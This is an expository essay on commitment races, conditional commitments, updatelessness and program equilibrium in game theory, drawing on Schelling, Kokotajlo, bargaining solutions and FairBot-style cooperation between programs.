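# Conditional Commitments and the Problem of Binding Oneself Too Early

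## Why agents commit early, and what it costs them

In game theory, a commitment is a binding restriction on one's own later choices. A buyer who signs away the right to pay more than a certain price has made one, and so has a general who burns the bridge behind his army. Giving up options would mostly hurt an agent alone in the world. It can help an agent among others, because they adjust to what they expect it to do, and if it can no longer give way, they have to. But the advantage usually goes to whoever commits first. An agent that hurries to be first commits while it still knows little about the world or the agents it will meet, and it may be held to a course that a bit more thought would have ruled out. Several writers have proposed conditional commitments as a remedy, such as "I will do A unless I learn B". How far these help is a hard question in decision theory and game theory.

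### Chicken, and the power to bind oneself

The usual illustration is the game of Chicken. Two drivers speed towards each other down the middle of a road, and each must either swerve or dare (drive straight on). The numbers are payoffs, with driver 1's listed first, and higher is better.

| | Driver 2 swerves | Driver 2 dares |
|---|---|---|
| **Driver 1 swerves** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **Driver 1 dares** | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

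An agent's best response is the action that gives it the highest payoff, taking what the others do as fixed. Against a driver who swerves, the best response is to dare, since 1 beats 0. Against a driver who dares, it is to swerve, since losing a little face (−1) is far better than crashing (−10). If a driver is unsure and thinks the other will dare with probability q, daring is worth 1 − 11q on average and swerving is worth −q, so daring is better only when q is below one in ten. In two outcomes, one driver dares, the other swerves, and both are playing best responses. Each driver prefers the one in which they dare, and the payoffs in the table don't determine which they will get.

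If driver 1 pulls off the steering wheel and throws it out of the window in full view of driver 2, driver 2 knows that driver 1 will go straight. Driver 2's best response is then to swerve, which gives driver 1 the payoff of 1.

The classic account of this manoeuvre comes from the economist Thomas Schelling. As Schelling (1980) put it in *The Strategy of Conflict*, a book that first came out in 1960, "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself." (In a short memoir, Schelling, in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, recalled that the idea came to him in graduate school, from reviews of a book on game theory that he had not read. He then spent five years in foreign-aid and military negotiations watching people use it.)

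Schelling's example is the sale of a house. The house is worth $20,000 to the buyer, who would like to pay $16,000, but merely announcing that limit achieves little. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party and agrees to forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. He would now lose more than $1,000 by buying at any price above $16,000, so his refusal to go higher is genuine, and the seller can take the $16,000 or keep the house. A commitment is credible when the other side has good reason to believe that the committed party will keep it, typically because breaking it would now leave that party worse off. The seller also has to know about the bet, since otherwise it restricts the buyer without helping him. Schelling saw that contracts of this kind bind less firmly than they seem to, because the seller might find the third party and offer a modest sum to call off the bet.

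Schelling set such practical difficulties aside by imagining a culture in which everyone treats an offer made under a certain oath as final. Whoever makes the first offer wins, and the bargaining ends. But suppose the two parties bargain by letter, so that the oath binds on signature but the other side learns of it only when the letter arrives. Both may then sign at incompatible prices before either letter arrives, and there is no sale. The equivalent in Chicken is that both drivers throw away their steering wheels and each gets −10.

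The danger also arises in real negotiations. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, described union officials who expect management to offer $1.60 and stir up their members to insist on $2. This makes the officials' position firm, because they could no longer settle for less even if they wanted to. But they also risk having committed to a figure that management cannot meet.

He also remarks, about the letters, that a party known to be out of reach of messages may have the upper hand, since news of the other side's commitment cannot deter it from making its own.

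### The commitment race

If an agent benefits from being unable to receive messages, it also benefits from committing before they arrive. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, an essay on a forum for AI safety research, described what happens when every agent reasons this way. In a commitment race, each agent gains by committing before it learns what the others have committed to, so they all commit too early.

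Kokotajlo had in mind agents he called "consequentialists", a word he used more narrowly than moral philosophers do. These agents choose entirely by the expected consequences of their actions and give no weight to history, including whether someone's earlier malice created the options they now face. Kokotajlo describes them as both bullies and cowards. They threaten anyone they expect to give in without retaliating, and they give in to credible threats themselves because they don't care how the threat came about. Concern for reputation often limits this behavior. A child who hands over lunch money today can expect to lose it again tomorrow, and so has a reason to resist. The race matters when the stakes are too high, or reputation too weak, for that reason to outweigh the threat.

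"First" in this argument does not mean first in time. *Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin) illustrates this with a variant of Chicken. One driver is a predictor who moves first, and the other, Alice, sees that move before making her own. The predictor can perfectly foresee Alice's policy, which is a rule that assigns an action to every situation she might observe. She might see the predictor swerve or dare, and she can respond to each by swerving or daring, so she has four possible policies.

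Suppose Alice's policy is to give the best response to whatever she sees, daring against a swerve and swerving against a dare. The predictor foresees this and dares, so Alice gets −1. Always swerving also gets her −1. If her policy is to copy the predictor's move, the predictor swerves and both get 0. If she always dares, the predictor swerves to avoid a crash, and she gets 1. Although Alice moves second, the predictor adapts to her policy. In Kokotajlo's terms, each agent learns about the others along its own timeline, and at each point it submits to whatever commitments it has learned of. Even thinking hard about an opponent is then risky, because an agent that works out the other's commitment before settling on its own will give way to it.

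The payoffs in the Chicken table show how strong the incentive to commit early can be. Driver 1 can commit to daring now or wait and think. Let r be the chance that driver 2 has already made the same commitment, unseen, and let s be the chance that driver 2 will have made it by the time driver 1 has finished thinking. Assume that a driver 2 who has not committed will see driver 1's commitment and swerve, and that if nobody commits, both swerve. Committing now is worth 1 − 11r, and waiting is worth −s. If waiting does not make driver 2 more likely to commit first, s equals r, and committing now is better only when r is under 10 per cent. If driver 1 is certain that driver 2 will have committed by then, s equals 1, and committing now is better for any r below 2/11, or about 18 per cent. The fear of coming second therefore nearly doubles the risk of a crash that driver 1 will accept. Driver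 2 can reason the same way, and if both commit, each gets −10 instead of the 0 they would have got if both had waited and neither had committed.

Kokotajlo compared the commitment race to the centipede game, in which two players take turns either passing, which makes a pot of money grow, or grabbing the larger share and ending the game. Both do well if they keep passing for a long time. But each does slightly better by grabbing one turn before the other would, and when both see this, the game ends almost at once. Likewise, agents in a commitment race would all gain from learning more before anyone committed, but each gains by committing a little sooner than the rest.

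Kokotajlo argued that even a clever agent can't be counted on to foresee the disaster and choose a better commitment. The agent does weigh the benefits of thinking longer, but the race to commit first makes it choose sooner than it otherwise would, when it is less wise than it would have become. To the objection that threats and destructive fights are fairly rare among people, he replied that they do happen, especially under anarchy, and that advanced AI systems might bind themselves far more easily than people can, by altering their own code. It is hard to say how strong this argument is. Kokotajlo called his claims strong, vaguely stated and weakly held, and said he was not certain the problem was big. The argument is about incentives and applies only to agents that can commit irrevocably and be noticed doing so. It includes no estimate of how often real agents would be in that position.

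### Two ideas of a fair share

A commitment race can end badly even when nobody in it wants to exploit anyone. In Kokotajlo's example, two agents each think briefly about commitment races and then bind themselves to resist, and heavily punish, anyone who tries to bully them. But their definitions of bullying differ slightly. One agent counts any demand for more than the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other any demand for more than the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. Because of this difference, they go to war when they meet years later.

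A numerical example shows how this could happen to two reasonable parties. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) defines a bargaining problem as the set of all agreements the parties could reach, together with what each gets if they reach none. Suppose players 1 and 2 can agree on any payoffs u1 and u2, neither below 0, for which u1 + u2 is at most 10 and u2 is at most 5. If they fight, each gets 0.

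The Nash solution, which John Nash proposed in 1950, is the agreement with the largest product of the two players' gains. Along the line u1 + u2 = 10, the product peaks at 5 × 5 = 25, and the limit on player 2 allows that point, so the Nash solution is (5, 5). Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, derived a different unique solution from a different set of axioms. Their solution divides the gains in proportion to the most each player could get, which is 10 for player 1 and 5 for player 2. On the same line, that two-to-one ratio gives about (6.67, 3.33).

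The two solutions disagree only because of the limit on player 2. Without it, both would give (5, 5). Player 2 can fairly say that the limit only removed agreements nobody was going to choose, so it should change nothing. (Nash made this an axiom, called independence of irrelevant alternatives.) Player 1 can fairly say that an equal split gives player 2 its maximum and player 1 only half of its own, whereas (6.67, 3.33) gives each two-thirds. If player 1 has committed to insisting on 6.67 and player 2 to insisting on 5, the demands add up to 11.67. There is only 10 to divide, so they fight and each gets 0.

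This kind of clash arises only in asymmetric games. In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) pointed out that every impartial standard recommends the same outcome in a symmetric game, while reasonable standards can recommend different outcomes in an asymmetric one. In one of their games, the two players can coordinate on an option that pays them 4 and 1 or on another that pays 2 and 2, and they get nothing if they fail to match. The first option has the higher total, the second gives the most to the worse-off player, and a coin toss between the two, worth 3 and 1.5 on average, has the highest product of payoffs. Stastny and colleagues also ran small simulations of games of this kind, using learning algorithms designed to bring about cooperation, and the algorithms failed to cooperate where such standards could conflict.

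People also sometimes choose standards out of self-interest. Nalebuff (2019), writing about how two sides should split a gain, observed that when two perspectives lead to different outcomes, each side will pick the one that favours it. He had seen this in his own negotiation over a $5 million saving, with a partner 2,000 times the size of his side.

*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023), however, reviews both solutions and concludes that Nash's may serve as a good Schelling point, an option that parties settle on without discussion because it stands out. If most agents saw it that way, fights like the one between players 1 and 2 would be rare. But they would have to reach that view before committing, and the race to commit first leaves them little time to study bargaining theory.

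### Updatelessness

When players 1 and 2 meet, either would do better to back down. Player 1 would get 5 instead of 0, and player 2 would get 3.33. An agent that recalculated at that moment would give in, and an opponent who could foresee this would press for more. They fight because neither recalculates. Decision theorists call an agent updateless if it chooses the policy that looked best given its earlier beliefs and keeps to it after learning more.

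The standard argument for committing early uses a puzzle called Counterfactual Mugging. A perfectly reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $100. On tails, it pays the agent $1,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid the $100 on heads. The coin has come up heads, and the question is whether the agent should pay.

Paying now gains the agent nothing. Before the toss, a policy of paying was worth $450 (half of −$100 plus half of $1,000), while a policy of refusing was worth nothing. An agent warned in advance could have signed a contract to forfeit a larger sum if it refused, much like Schelling's buyer. Nesov deliberately ruled this out when he introduced the puzzle in the forum post *Counterfactual Mugging*, by having the agent first hear of the game after the coin has landed. (In his version the coin's sides were reversed and the prize was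 $10,000, which made the policy of paying worth $4,950.) An updateless agent needs no contract, because it follows the policy that was best before the toss, and that policy includes paying. Alice's policy of always daring has the same structure. Seeing the predictor dare would make swerving look better, but the predictor swerves because she would dare anyway.

An updateless agent can still learn things and act on them, since a policy may assign different actions to different observations, and the best one often does. But the agent always judges the policy from the same point of view. This is why Kokotajlo likened going updateless to making many commitments at once, and why he saw strong incentives to do it as soon as possible, since an agent that others know to be updateless is hard to coerce.

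An agent that commits early also remains bound by its initial beliefs. Suppose the coin in the puzzle lands heads 95 times in 100, but the agent believed it was fair when it committed to paying. Its policy then loses $45 on average. The policy could have said what to do on finding evidence of a loaded coin, but only if the agent had considered that possibility beforehand.

### Being unsure and being unaware

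An agent can fall short of full knowledge by being unsure or by being unaware. It is unsure when it has a possibility in mind but does not know whether it holds, and unaware when it has not conceived of the possibility at all. For example, a newcomer to a board game may be unsure whether a certain move is legal and unaware that some crucial rule exists. Macé and colleagues used the board game to introduce unawareness and awareness growth, which is coming to conceive of a possibility one had not thought of before. The newcomer's awareness grows if they discover the rule halfway through the game.

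Their Chicken example shows how the difference affects a commitment. Besides the normal predictor, who adapts to Alice's policy, there may be a crazy one who dares no matter what. If Alice knows this and puts the chance of a crazy predictor at p, she can compare her options. Always daring is worth 1 − 11p. Swerving when she sees a dare is worth −1, because both kinds of predictor will then dare. So she should commit to daring only if p is below 2/11. (Macé and colleagues, with slightly different payoffs, put the threshold at one in ten.) She may misjudge p, but her calculation at least includes the danger.

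If the agent has never considered that a predictor might be crazy, she has no probability p for that possibility, and always daring looks certain to yield 1. If three in ten predictors are in fact crazy, always daring yields −2.3 on average, and she would have done better to accept −1. Being cautious about probabilities would not have helped her, because she had not assigned one to this possibility.

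Philosophers have a well-developed theory of how beliefs should change in response to new evidence, but they still disagree about how beliefs should change when someone becomes aware of new possibilities. Pettigrew, in *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?*, wrote that there was no satisfactory theory of how to handle new possibilities. De Canson, in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, disagreed, arguing that orthodox Bayesianism, the standard theory of rational belief, is particularly well suited to this. Most people had thought that Bayesianism would need "catchall" propositions, roughly "something I have not thought of", which were supposed to be defective. Even if de Canson is right about belief, an agent choosing a policy has a further problem, because it can give some probability to "something I have not thought of" without knowing what to do when that thing turns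 up.

Early commitment makes this worse because, as Macé and colleagues noted, the sooner an agent commits, the less time it has had to think of the relevant considerations. They feared it might miss, among other things, its counterparts' attitudes to fairness. If player 1, which demands 6.67, knows about both bargaining solutions and merely doubts that it will ever meet a believer in Nash's, it can still weigh the chance of a fight or include a rule for that meeting in its policy. But if it has never heard of Nash's solution, player 2's demand for 5 will look like bullying, and player 1 will apply the rule it already has for bullies.

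## What a conditional commitment is, and the case for it

Player 1 had committed to demand 6.67 from everyone it met, whatever it learned about them. It would have avoided the fight with player 2 if it had instead committed to demand 6.67 unless the other party had already committed to the Nash solution, and to settle for 5 in that case. That would have been a conditional commitment, one whose required action depends on what the agent has learned by the time it acts. The "unless" part is its exception clause, which names the cases that do not require the main action.

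Conditional and unconditional commitments both fix a policy now. A commitment is unconditional if its policy assigns the same action to every situation, and conditional otherwise. Alice, a driver whose opponent (the predictor) foresees her policy, has four policies to choose from. "Always dare" and "always swerve" are unconditional, while copying the predictor's move and doing the opposite are conditional. All four bind her equally. For example, if she has committed to copying and the predictor swerves, she has to swerve too and get 0, even though daring would now get her 1.

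Conditions can also put pressure on others. In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo recalls a friend who, as a toddler, used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. If she had been able to bind herself to the threat, it would have been a conditional commitment. The pressure would have come entirely from the condition, because her parents would have had no reason to hand over the candy if she were going to hold her breath whatever they did. An exception clause, by contrast, is usually meant to spare the agent an action it would regret. But an opponent can use either kind of condition to work out how to get the response it wants.

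Few commitments are strictly unconditional, because each applies only within some domain. Schelling's buyer bet a third party that he would not pay more than $16,000 for the house. If they never discussed whether he could pay $16,500 with the furniture included, neither of them knows exactly what he has committed to. Someone who vows never to do X may believe that the vow has no exceptions without having examined what counts as X.

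### Revocable, delayed and vague commitments

A commitment is revocable if the agent keeps the right to cancel it. Suppose Alice announces that she will dare but can change her mind at any moment. The predictor can dare and count on her to swerve, so her announcement has no effect. If she instead makes a conditional commitment that binds her to dare unless the road is icy, she has no choice on a dry road, and the predictor knows it. The difference between the two kinds of commitment shrinks as the exception gets wider. "I will dare unless I come to think better of it" has the form of a conditional commitment but leaves her as free as before.

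Being able to back out can be useful. Kokotajlo writes that when he first learned about updatelessness he resolved to be updateless from then on, and that he is now glad he couldn't commit to it. In an intermediate case, an agent might normally ignore a certain fact but, in some circumstances, run a long calculation to decide whether to drop its commitment. There is then a definite answer to whether it is really committed, but others may need too much computation to work it out.

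A conditional commitment, including its exceptions, binds from the start, whereas a delayed commitment binds only from a later date. A buyer who promises on Monday that from Friday she will pay no more than $16,000 can still pay $17,000 on Wednesday. Delay gives the parties time to discover that their commitments clash and to withdraw them, but nobody has the advantage of being bound until the delay ends.

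A vague commitment leaves it unclear what the agent has to do. "I will not let anyone bully me" is vague until the agent has settled what counts as bullying. A conditional commitment may be long and complicated, but it specifies what the agent will do in every case it covers. An opponent can adjust to a commitment only if they can tell what it requires.

### What a condition can refer to

The simplest conditions are facts about the world, such as whether a survey finds oil or whether a coin is loaded. Both sides can often check such facts, and most don't depend on what the agent commits to.

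A condition can also refer to the agent's own later beliefs. A lender might commit to making a loan unless he comes to think the borrower will probably default, so he doesn't need to list in advance every sign of trouble that might change his mind. Bargainers could similarly commit now to agree on a shared picture of the world when they meet, and then to apply a particular bargaining solution to it. They would be acting on what they knew at the meeting rather than what they knew when they committed. But they would still have to choose the solution in advance, and they could disagree about that even if they agreed on every fact. Conditions about beliefs are also hard to enforce. The borrower can't see what the lender believes, so the lender can claim the exception whenever the loan no longer suits him.

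Finally, a condition can refer to what other agents have committed to, as in "unless I find an agent with commitment X". *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2026), which is about preventing catastrophic failures of cooperation between powerful AI systems, gives the example of a system that will cooperate if and only if its counterpart is committed to the same strategy. Another agent's commitment is also a fact about the world, but an unusual one, because that agent may have chosen it with one's own commitment in mind. The amount of oil a survey finds doesn't depend on what the oil company has committed to, but a driver who foresees that Alice will give way to a committed opponent has a reason to commit.

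### Choosing which facts to act on

Work on updateless agents has produced a simple formalism for comparing commitments. In it, an agent acts on a fact if its action would have been different had the fact been different. Let S be the set of all facts the agent could act on later. Each commitment specifies a subset of S that the agent will not act on.

Suppose S has three members: whether the other driver dares (p), whether the road is icy (q) and whether anyone is watching (r). S then has eight subsets. If Alice names the empty set, she may react to anything, so she has made no commitment. If she names all of S, she can react to nothing and does the same thing every time, which is an unconditional commitment. If she names only p, she ignores the other driver's move but can still swerve because of ice.

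The eight subsets form a lattice, an ordering in which any two members have a smallest member that includes both and a largest member that both include. Ignoring p and q is more restrictive than ignoring p alone. But ignoring only p and ignoring only q cannot be ranked, since each leaves Alice free to act on something the other rules out. So there may be no answer to which of two agents is "more committed".

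Real agents might learn any of infinitely many facts. Even if these facts are countable, meaning they can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, they have uncountably many subsets. An agent can adopt only a commitment that some finite program specifies, and there are only countably many such programs, so almost all the subsets are unavailable to it. It can list a finite number of facts to ignore, or a finite number to act on while ignoring the rest. For anything else it needs a rule. The rule might be crude, such as ignoring every message that contains the word "dare", or elaborate, such as running a copy of the agent's entire reasoning on each new fact to decide whether it should count.

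An elaborate rule may sort the facts better, but an agent that commits to it will know less about what it is agreeing to do. The agent will know how the rule treats only some facts, and many of the facts will be ones it has never thought of. Committing to such a rule isn't necessarily foolish. People agree to accept an arbitrator's ruling without knowing what it will be, because they trust the procedure. But they take a bigger risk when they understand the procedure less.

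Facts can also be connected, so reacting to one can mean reacting indirectly to another. If Alice ignores the other driver's move but reacts when the spectators gasp, and they gasp whenever that driver dares, she is indirectly reacting to the driver's move.

The lattice leaves out how a committed agent responds to the facts it acts on, which also matters. For example, copying the predictor's move and doing the opposite both depend only on p, but copying is worth 0 to Alice and doing the opposite is worth −1.

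### The argument from information

A reader of Kokotajlo's essay replied that he had undervalued conditional commitments. In the reader's view, early commitment is a problem only because the agent may be wrong about the world. But a commitment can depend on whatever information the agent has when it acts, so the agent can get the advantage of committing early without binding itself to its current mistakes. Other agents also gain a reason to correct those mistakes, because they know the agent will act on what it learns.

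The reply also explained why people are suspicious of oaths with exceptions. People look for excuses, their behaviour is hard to predict, and they are bad at applying complicated rules, so a simple oath holds them better than a subtle one. But what makes a commitment useful is that others can predict the behaviour. Agents that could follow a complicated rule reliably, and read one another's rules, would have no need to be rigid. (Kokotajlo answered that an agent must still work out which exceptions to make, which takes the kind of thinking that the race discourages.)

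The claim that early commitment hurts only because of mistaken beliefs about the world is nearly right, provided "the world" is understood broadly enough to include other players' commitments. Players 1 and 2 could both have known exactly what there was to divide and what each agreement was worth to the other, but they didn't know each other's commitments. Similarly, if two drivers throw out their steering wheels at the same moment, neither could have learned of the other's commitment through research beforehand, because the other had not yet made it.

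By the definition of a policy, a commitment can depend on later information, although the agent has to get the information in time and have a clause that covers it. The step from there to the conclusion is the weak point, because it assumes that an agent never loses by letting its action depend on more information.

### An agent on its own

The assumption is sound for an agent whose results do not depend on what others expect of it. Suppose a company can go ahead with a project or decline it. The project pays 10 with probability 0.7 and loses 20 otherwise, and declining pays 0. An unconditional commitment to go ahead is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 on average. If a survey will reveal before work starts whether the project is good, a commitment to go ahead unless the result is bad is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7 on average.

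The survey doesn't have to be perfect. If it is right 80 per cent of the time, whether the project is good or bad, the company gains 10 in 56 per cent of cases and loses 20 in 6 per cent, which averages 4.4. More generally, if the survey is right with probability a, the conditional commitment is worth 13a − 6. That is more than the unconditional commitment is worth only when a is above 7/13, or about 54 per cent. If the survey is less accurate than that, the company should go ahead whatever the survey finds.

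The statistician I. J. Good published a general proof in 1967 that free information cannot make an agent worse off on average, by the agent's own lights. Take whichever action looks best now. After learning something, the agent can still choose that action, so the best action open to it then must be at least as good in the light of what it has learned. This is true for every result the agent might learn. Averaging over the results, each weighted by its present probability, gives

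average over results of (value of the best action given the result) ≥ value of the action that is best now.

The left side is strictly larger if some possible result would make a different action better. In the company's case, the left side is 7 and the right side is 1, so the survey is worth 6.

The proof relies on several assumptions. The information must be free. If the survey cost more than 6, the company should do without it. The agent must revise its probabilities by the standard rule for learning from evidence and then choose the action with the highest expected payoff. It must also have a probability for each possible result beforehand, which it cannot have for a result it has never conceived of. Finally, the probability of each result must not depend on how the agent plans to respond to it.

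Under these assumptions, making no commitment and waiting for the survey would also be worth 7 to the company. A conditional commitment becomes useful if, say, a supplier will reserve equipment only for a customer who signs today. The company can then sign and still avoid the bad projects.

### When others foresee the response

Alice's situation violates the last of those assumptions. Whichever move she sees, "dare unless the other driver dares" does at least as well as "always dare", because the exception only prevents a crash. But this is the policy of best responses, and a predictor who foresees it will dare, leaving her with −1 instead of 1.

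Alice knows exactly what move the predictor has made and gives the best response to it. The value of a policy is the sum of its payoffs in each situation, weighted by the probability that the situation arises. The probability that Alice sees a dare is 0 under one of her policies and 1 under the other, but Good's proof treats that probability as fixed.

The exception is still better than always daring if more than 2/11 of the drivers she might meet will dare no matter what. But she can do better with a condition that the predictor cannot influence. Suppose that on one day in five rust jams the predictor's steering, forcing it to go straight, and that Alice can see when this has happened. A commitment to dare unless the steering has rusted is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6. Always daring is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−10) = −1.2, and daring unless she sees a dare is worth −1. The rust condition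 lets her give way when the predictor cannot swerve, without giving it a reason to dare when it can. But if the predictor can jam its own steering and make the damage look like rust, it will do so every day, and Alice will be back to −1.

So the argument from information is sound for surveys, weather and anything else that the agent's commitment doesn't affect, but it fails for facts that depend on how others respond to the commitment, including many of those that matter most in a commitment race.

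### Learning and bargaining strength

Alice faces a general trade-off. The more facts an agent lets itself act on, the better it can suit its actions to its circumstances. But if others know how the agent will respond to a fact, and can bring that fact about, they gain power over the agent. The agent can deny them that power by refusing to act on the fact, but then it has to behave as if it had never learned it.

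The same trade-off applies to things an agent could find out just by thinking. In one version of Counterfactual Mugging, the trillionth digit of pi replaces the coin, with even counting as heads and odd as tails. An agent that does not know the digit has the same reason to commit to paying as it had before the coin toss. If it instead plans to work out the digit and act on the answer, it will refuse to pay if the digit is even, so it can expect nothing from the predictor if the digit is odd.

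But knowing the digit might be useful in other ways. If the agent knew that the only other use would be to answer a question on a quiz show, it could remove the conflict completely by making a conditional commitment to work out the digit for the quiz and ignore it for every other purpose. However, agents seldom know in advance all the uses a piece of knowledge will have, or all the ways others could exploit the fact that they have it.

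An agent that learns everything first and then decides which information to use still needs some way of making that decision. If the decision depends on everything it has learned, others can still influence it through what it learns. Otherwise, the agent has settled in advance what to ignore, and may have chosen badly.

Defenders of updatelessness argue that an updateless agent never needs to stay ignorant, because it responds to whatever it learns in the way its earlier self would have wanted. Information could harm it only if another agent went out of its way to punish it for knowing, and that agent would lose by doing so. If always daring is Alice's best policy, for example, she can watch the predictor as closely as she likes and will dare even if she sees it dare.

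Critics accept this. When they describe an updateless agent as afraid of information, they mean that it has decided, from its early beliefs, not to let certain actions depend on certain facts. They worry about how it makes that decision. If Alice thinks that 5 per cent of drivers will dare no matter what and the rest are predictors, she will commit to ignoring a dare, but if she thinks the figure is 30 per cent, she will commit to giving way. No rule gives the right answer for all beliefs, and she has to choose before she can learn whether hers are accurate. Two agents may then choose policies that clash, either because their early beliefs differ or because each is nearly certain that the other will yield.

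The critics seem to have the stronger argument about commitment races. An agent that already has a good policy can safely learn about its opponents, but the race puts pressure on agents that are still choosing one. They can't learn safely, because anything they learn about their opponents may affect the choice.

Some have suggested that the agent should act freely on whatever it works out by reasoning and be updateless only about what it observes. It would then never have a motive to avoid thinking clearly. But the philosopher W. V. O. Quine denied that there is a sharp boundary between truths of reason and truths of observation. Even with a sharp boundary, others that did not follow this rule could exploit an agent that did. They could commit to a demand and rely on that agent to work out that they had done so. A looser approach is to identify kinds of facts that are usually safe to act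 on and to be wary of the rest. This could help a lot in practice, though agents with different early beliefs might again disagree about which facts are safe.

### What others would choose to reveal

The argument from information also included the claim that others would have a reason to correct the agent's beliefs, which is true only if they would gain from those beliefs being accurate. A partner who shares the project's losses will make sure the company hears about a bad survey, but a contractor who earns a fee of 2 only if the project goes ahead will not.

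Suppose the contractor has the survey and can show or hide it, but cannot forge it. If the company has committed to going ahead unless it sees a bad survey, the contractor will hide the bad ones. The company will then go ahead every time, so its commitment will be worth 1, the same as if it had no exception. If the company has instead committed to declining unless it sees a good survey, the contractor will show every good one, and the commitment will be worth 7. The difference of 6 comes from what the company does when it sees no survey. If the company could read the survey itself, the two commitments would lead to the same actions.

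The company could also commit to going ahead unless it sees a bad survey, and to paying the contractor 3 for showing it one. The contractor would rather have 3 than its fee of 2, so it would hand over any bad survey. Surveys are bad three times in ten, so the payments would cost 0.9 on average, leaving the company with 6.1. Others would then have a reason to correct the company's beliefs, but only because the company pays them to.

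If the contractor decides whether there will be a survey, it may prefer not to have one. Going ahead is worthwhile for the company whenever the chance of success is above two-thirds, and without a survey the company puts that chance at 70 per cent. Since the company will go ahead without a survey, the contractor could lose its fee by doing one and has nothing to gain.

The incentives are worse in Chicken, because every opponent wants Alice to believe that it can't turn. Her exception for rusted steering gives all of them a reason to claim that their steering is rusted, whether or not it is. The exception is therefore useful only to the extent that she can check such claims.

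*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* points out that computer systems could be much better than humans at making their internal workings legible to others and at making sophisticated conditional commitments. The paper studies agents that can also make their disclosures conditional. Such an agent might reveal what it knows only to a counterpart that has committed to using the information in a certain way. The Center on Long-Term Risk mentions a related possibility, that an AI system could deploy subagents bound to instructions others can audit. It also warns that such abilities could make conflict worse by letting several parties lock in incompatible demands.

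## Conditions that refer to other agents' commitments

Player 1's exception for anyone already committed to the Nash solution would have settled the dispute at 5 each, because player 2's commitment had no exceptions. But suppose player 2 had made a similar exception, committing to insist on 5 unless the other party had committed to the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, and to accept 3.33 in that case.

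It is now unclear whether either exception applies. If "committed to the Nash solution" means "will in fact insist on 5", either player could insist while the other gives way. Both outcomes are consistent with the two commitments, so the commitments don't determine what either player has to do. If the phrase refers only to the demand each player names first, both exceptions apply. Player 1 then asks for 5, player 2 asks for 3.33, and the remaining 1.67 goes to nobody.

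### Two promises that settle nothing

The standard game for studying this problem is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players choose once, at the same time, whether to cooperate or defect. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) used these payoffs, with player 1's listed first.

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
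| **Player 1 defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each player gets 1 more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the other player does. Without commitments, both players defect and get 1, although both would rather have 3.

Suppose each of two players promises, "I will cooperate if you do, and defect if you don't." Both promises are kept if both players cooperate, but also if both defect. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) gives this example and a worse one, in which one player commits to matching the other's action and the other to doing the opposite. No pair of actions satisfies both commitments. Two shops have the same problem if each advertises a price of $500 and promises to undercut any competitor by $50, since they can't each be $50 cheaper than the other.

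In 1971, the game theorist Nigel Howard tried to avoid such circles with a hierarchy that starts with plain actions, then adds rules for responding to actions, then rules for responding to those rules, and so on without end. The theory has had few applications, perhaps because it was so complex.

Kalai and colleagues had a simpler solution, which lets a commitment depend on the other player's commitment but not on the action that commitment produces. If each shop promises to charge $50 less than the price printed in its competitor's advertisement, and both advertisements list $500, both shops sell at $450. The promises aren't circular because the printed prices stay the same whatever the shops end up charging.

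Their other example is a divorce with the payoffs of a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each spouse may hire a lawyer, and the lawyers know one another's types. A tough lawyer is always aggressive. A flexible lawyer cooperates with another flexible lawyer and is aggressive towards everyone else, including a spouse without a lawyer. If both spouses hire flexible lawyers, each gets 3, and a spouse who switched to anything else would get at most 1. Hiring a flexible lawyer is at least as good as the alternatives whatever the other spouse does.

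The lawyers in this story can see which type they are facing. Other agents need some way of recognising the commitment that their condition refers to, and researchers studying program games have proposed several. In a program game, each player submits a program that can read the other players' programs before it chooses an action. The players can't intervene afterwards, so submitting a program is a commitment. Two programs form a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different program while the other player's stayed the same. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2013), in *Program equilibrium*, credit a 1988 paper by J. V. Howard with the idea and Moshe Tennenholtz, whose own *Program equilibrium* came out in 2004, with developing it formally.

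### Comparing texts

Tennenholtz's program for the Prisoner's Dilemma compares the opponent's text with its own, which it can reproduce using standard programming tricks. It cooperates if the two texts are identical and defects otherwise. Two copies of this program cooperate, and each player gets 3. A player who submitted anything else would face a defector and get at most 1, so the two copies are in equilibrium.

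This construction avoids circularity because the text is fixed before either program runs. The program needs to read its opponent's entire text, but it doesn't have to interpret it or predict what the opponent will do.

Tennenholtz's approach, however, needs an opponent who has submitted exactly the same text. Andrew Critch's *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment to one copy makes the two defect against each other, even though the comment doesn't change how the program works. Two players who want to cooperate and know Tennenholtz's idea could still get 1 each because they formatted their programs differently.

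A player could instead give the program a list of acceptable texts. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, objected that someone would then have to do all the reasoning beforehand, outside the program. They wanted a program that could determine whether an unfamiliar opponent was worth cooperating with.

### Proving that the other will cooperate

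FairBot is a program that searches for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. If it finds one, it cooperates. Otherwise, it defects. If its axioms don't prove falsehoods, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.

Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though they seem to bring back the circle, because each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. Vladimir Slepnev first showed this in an unpublished draft. They cooperate because of Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic about formal systems that include ordinary arithmetic. If such a system can prove "if S has a proof, then S is true", it can prove S itself.

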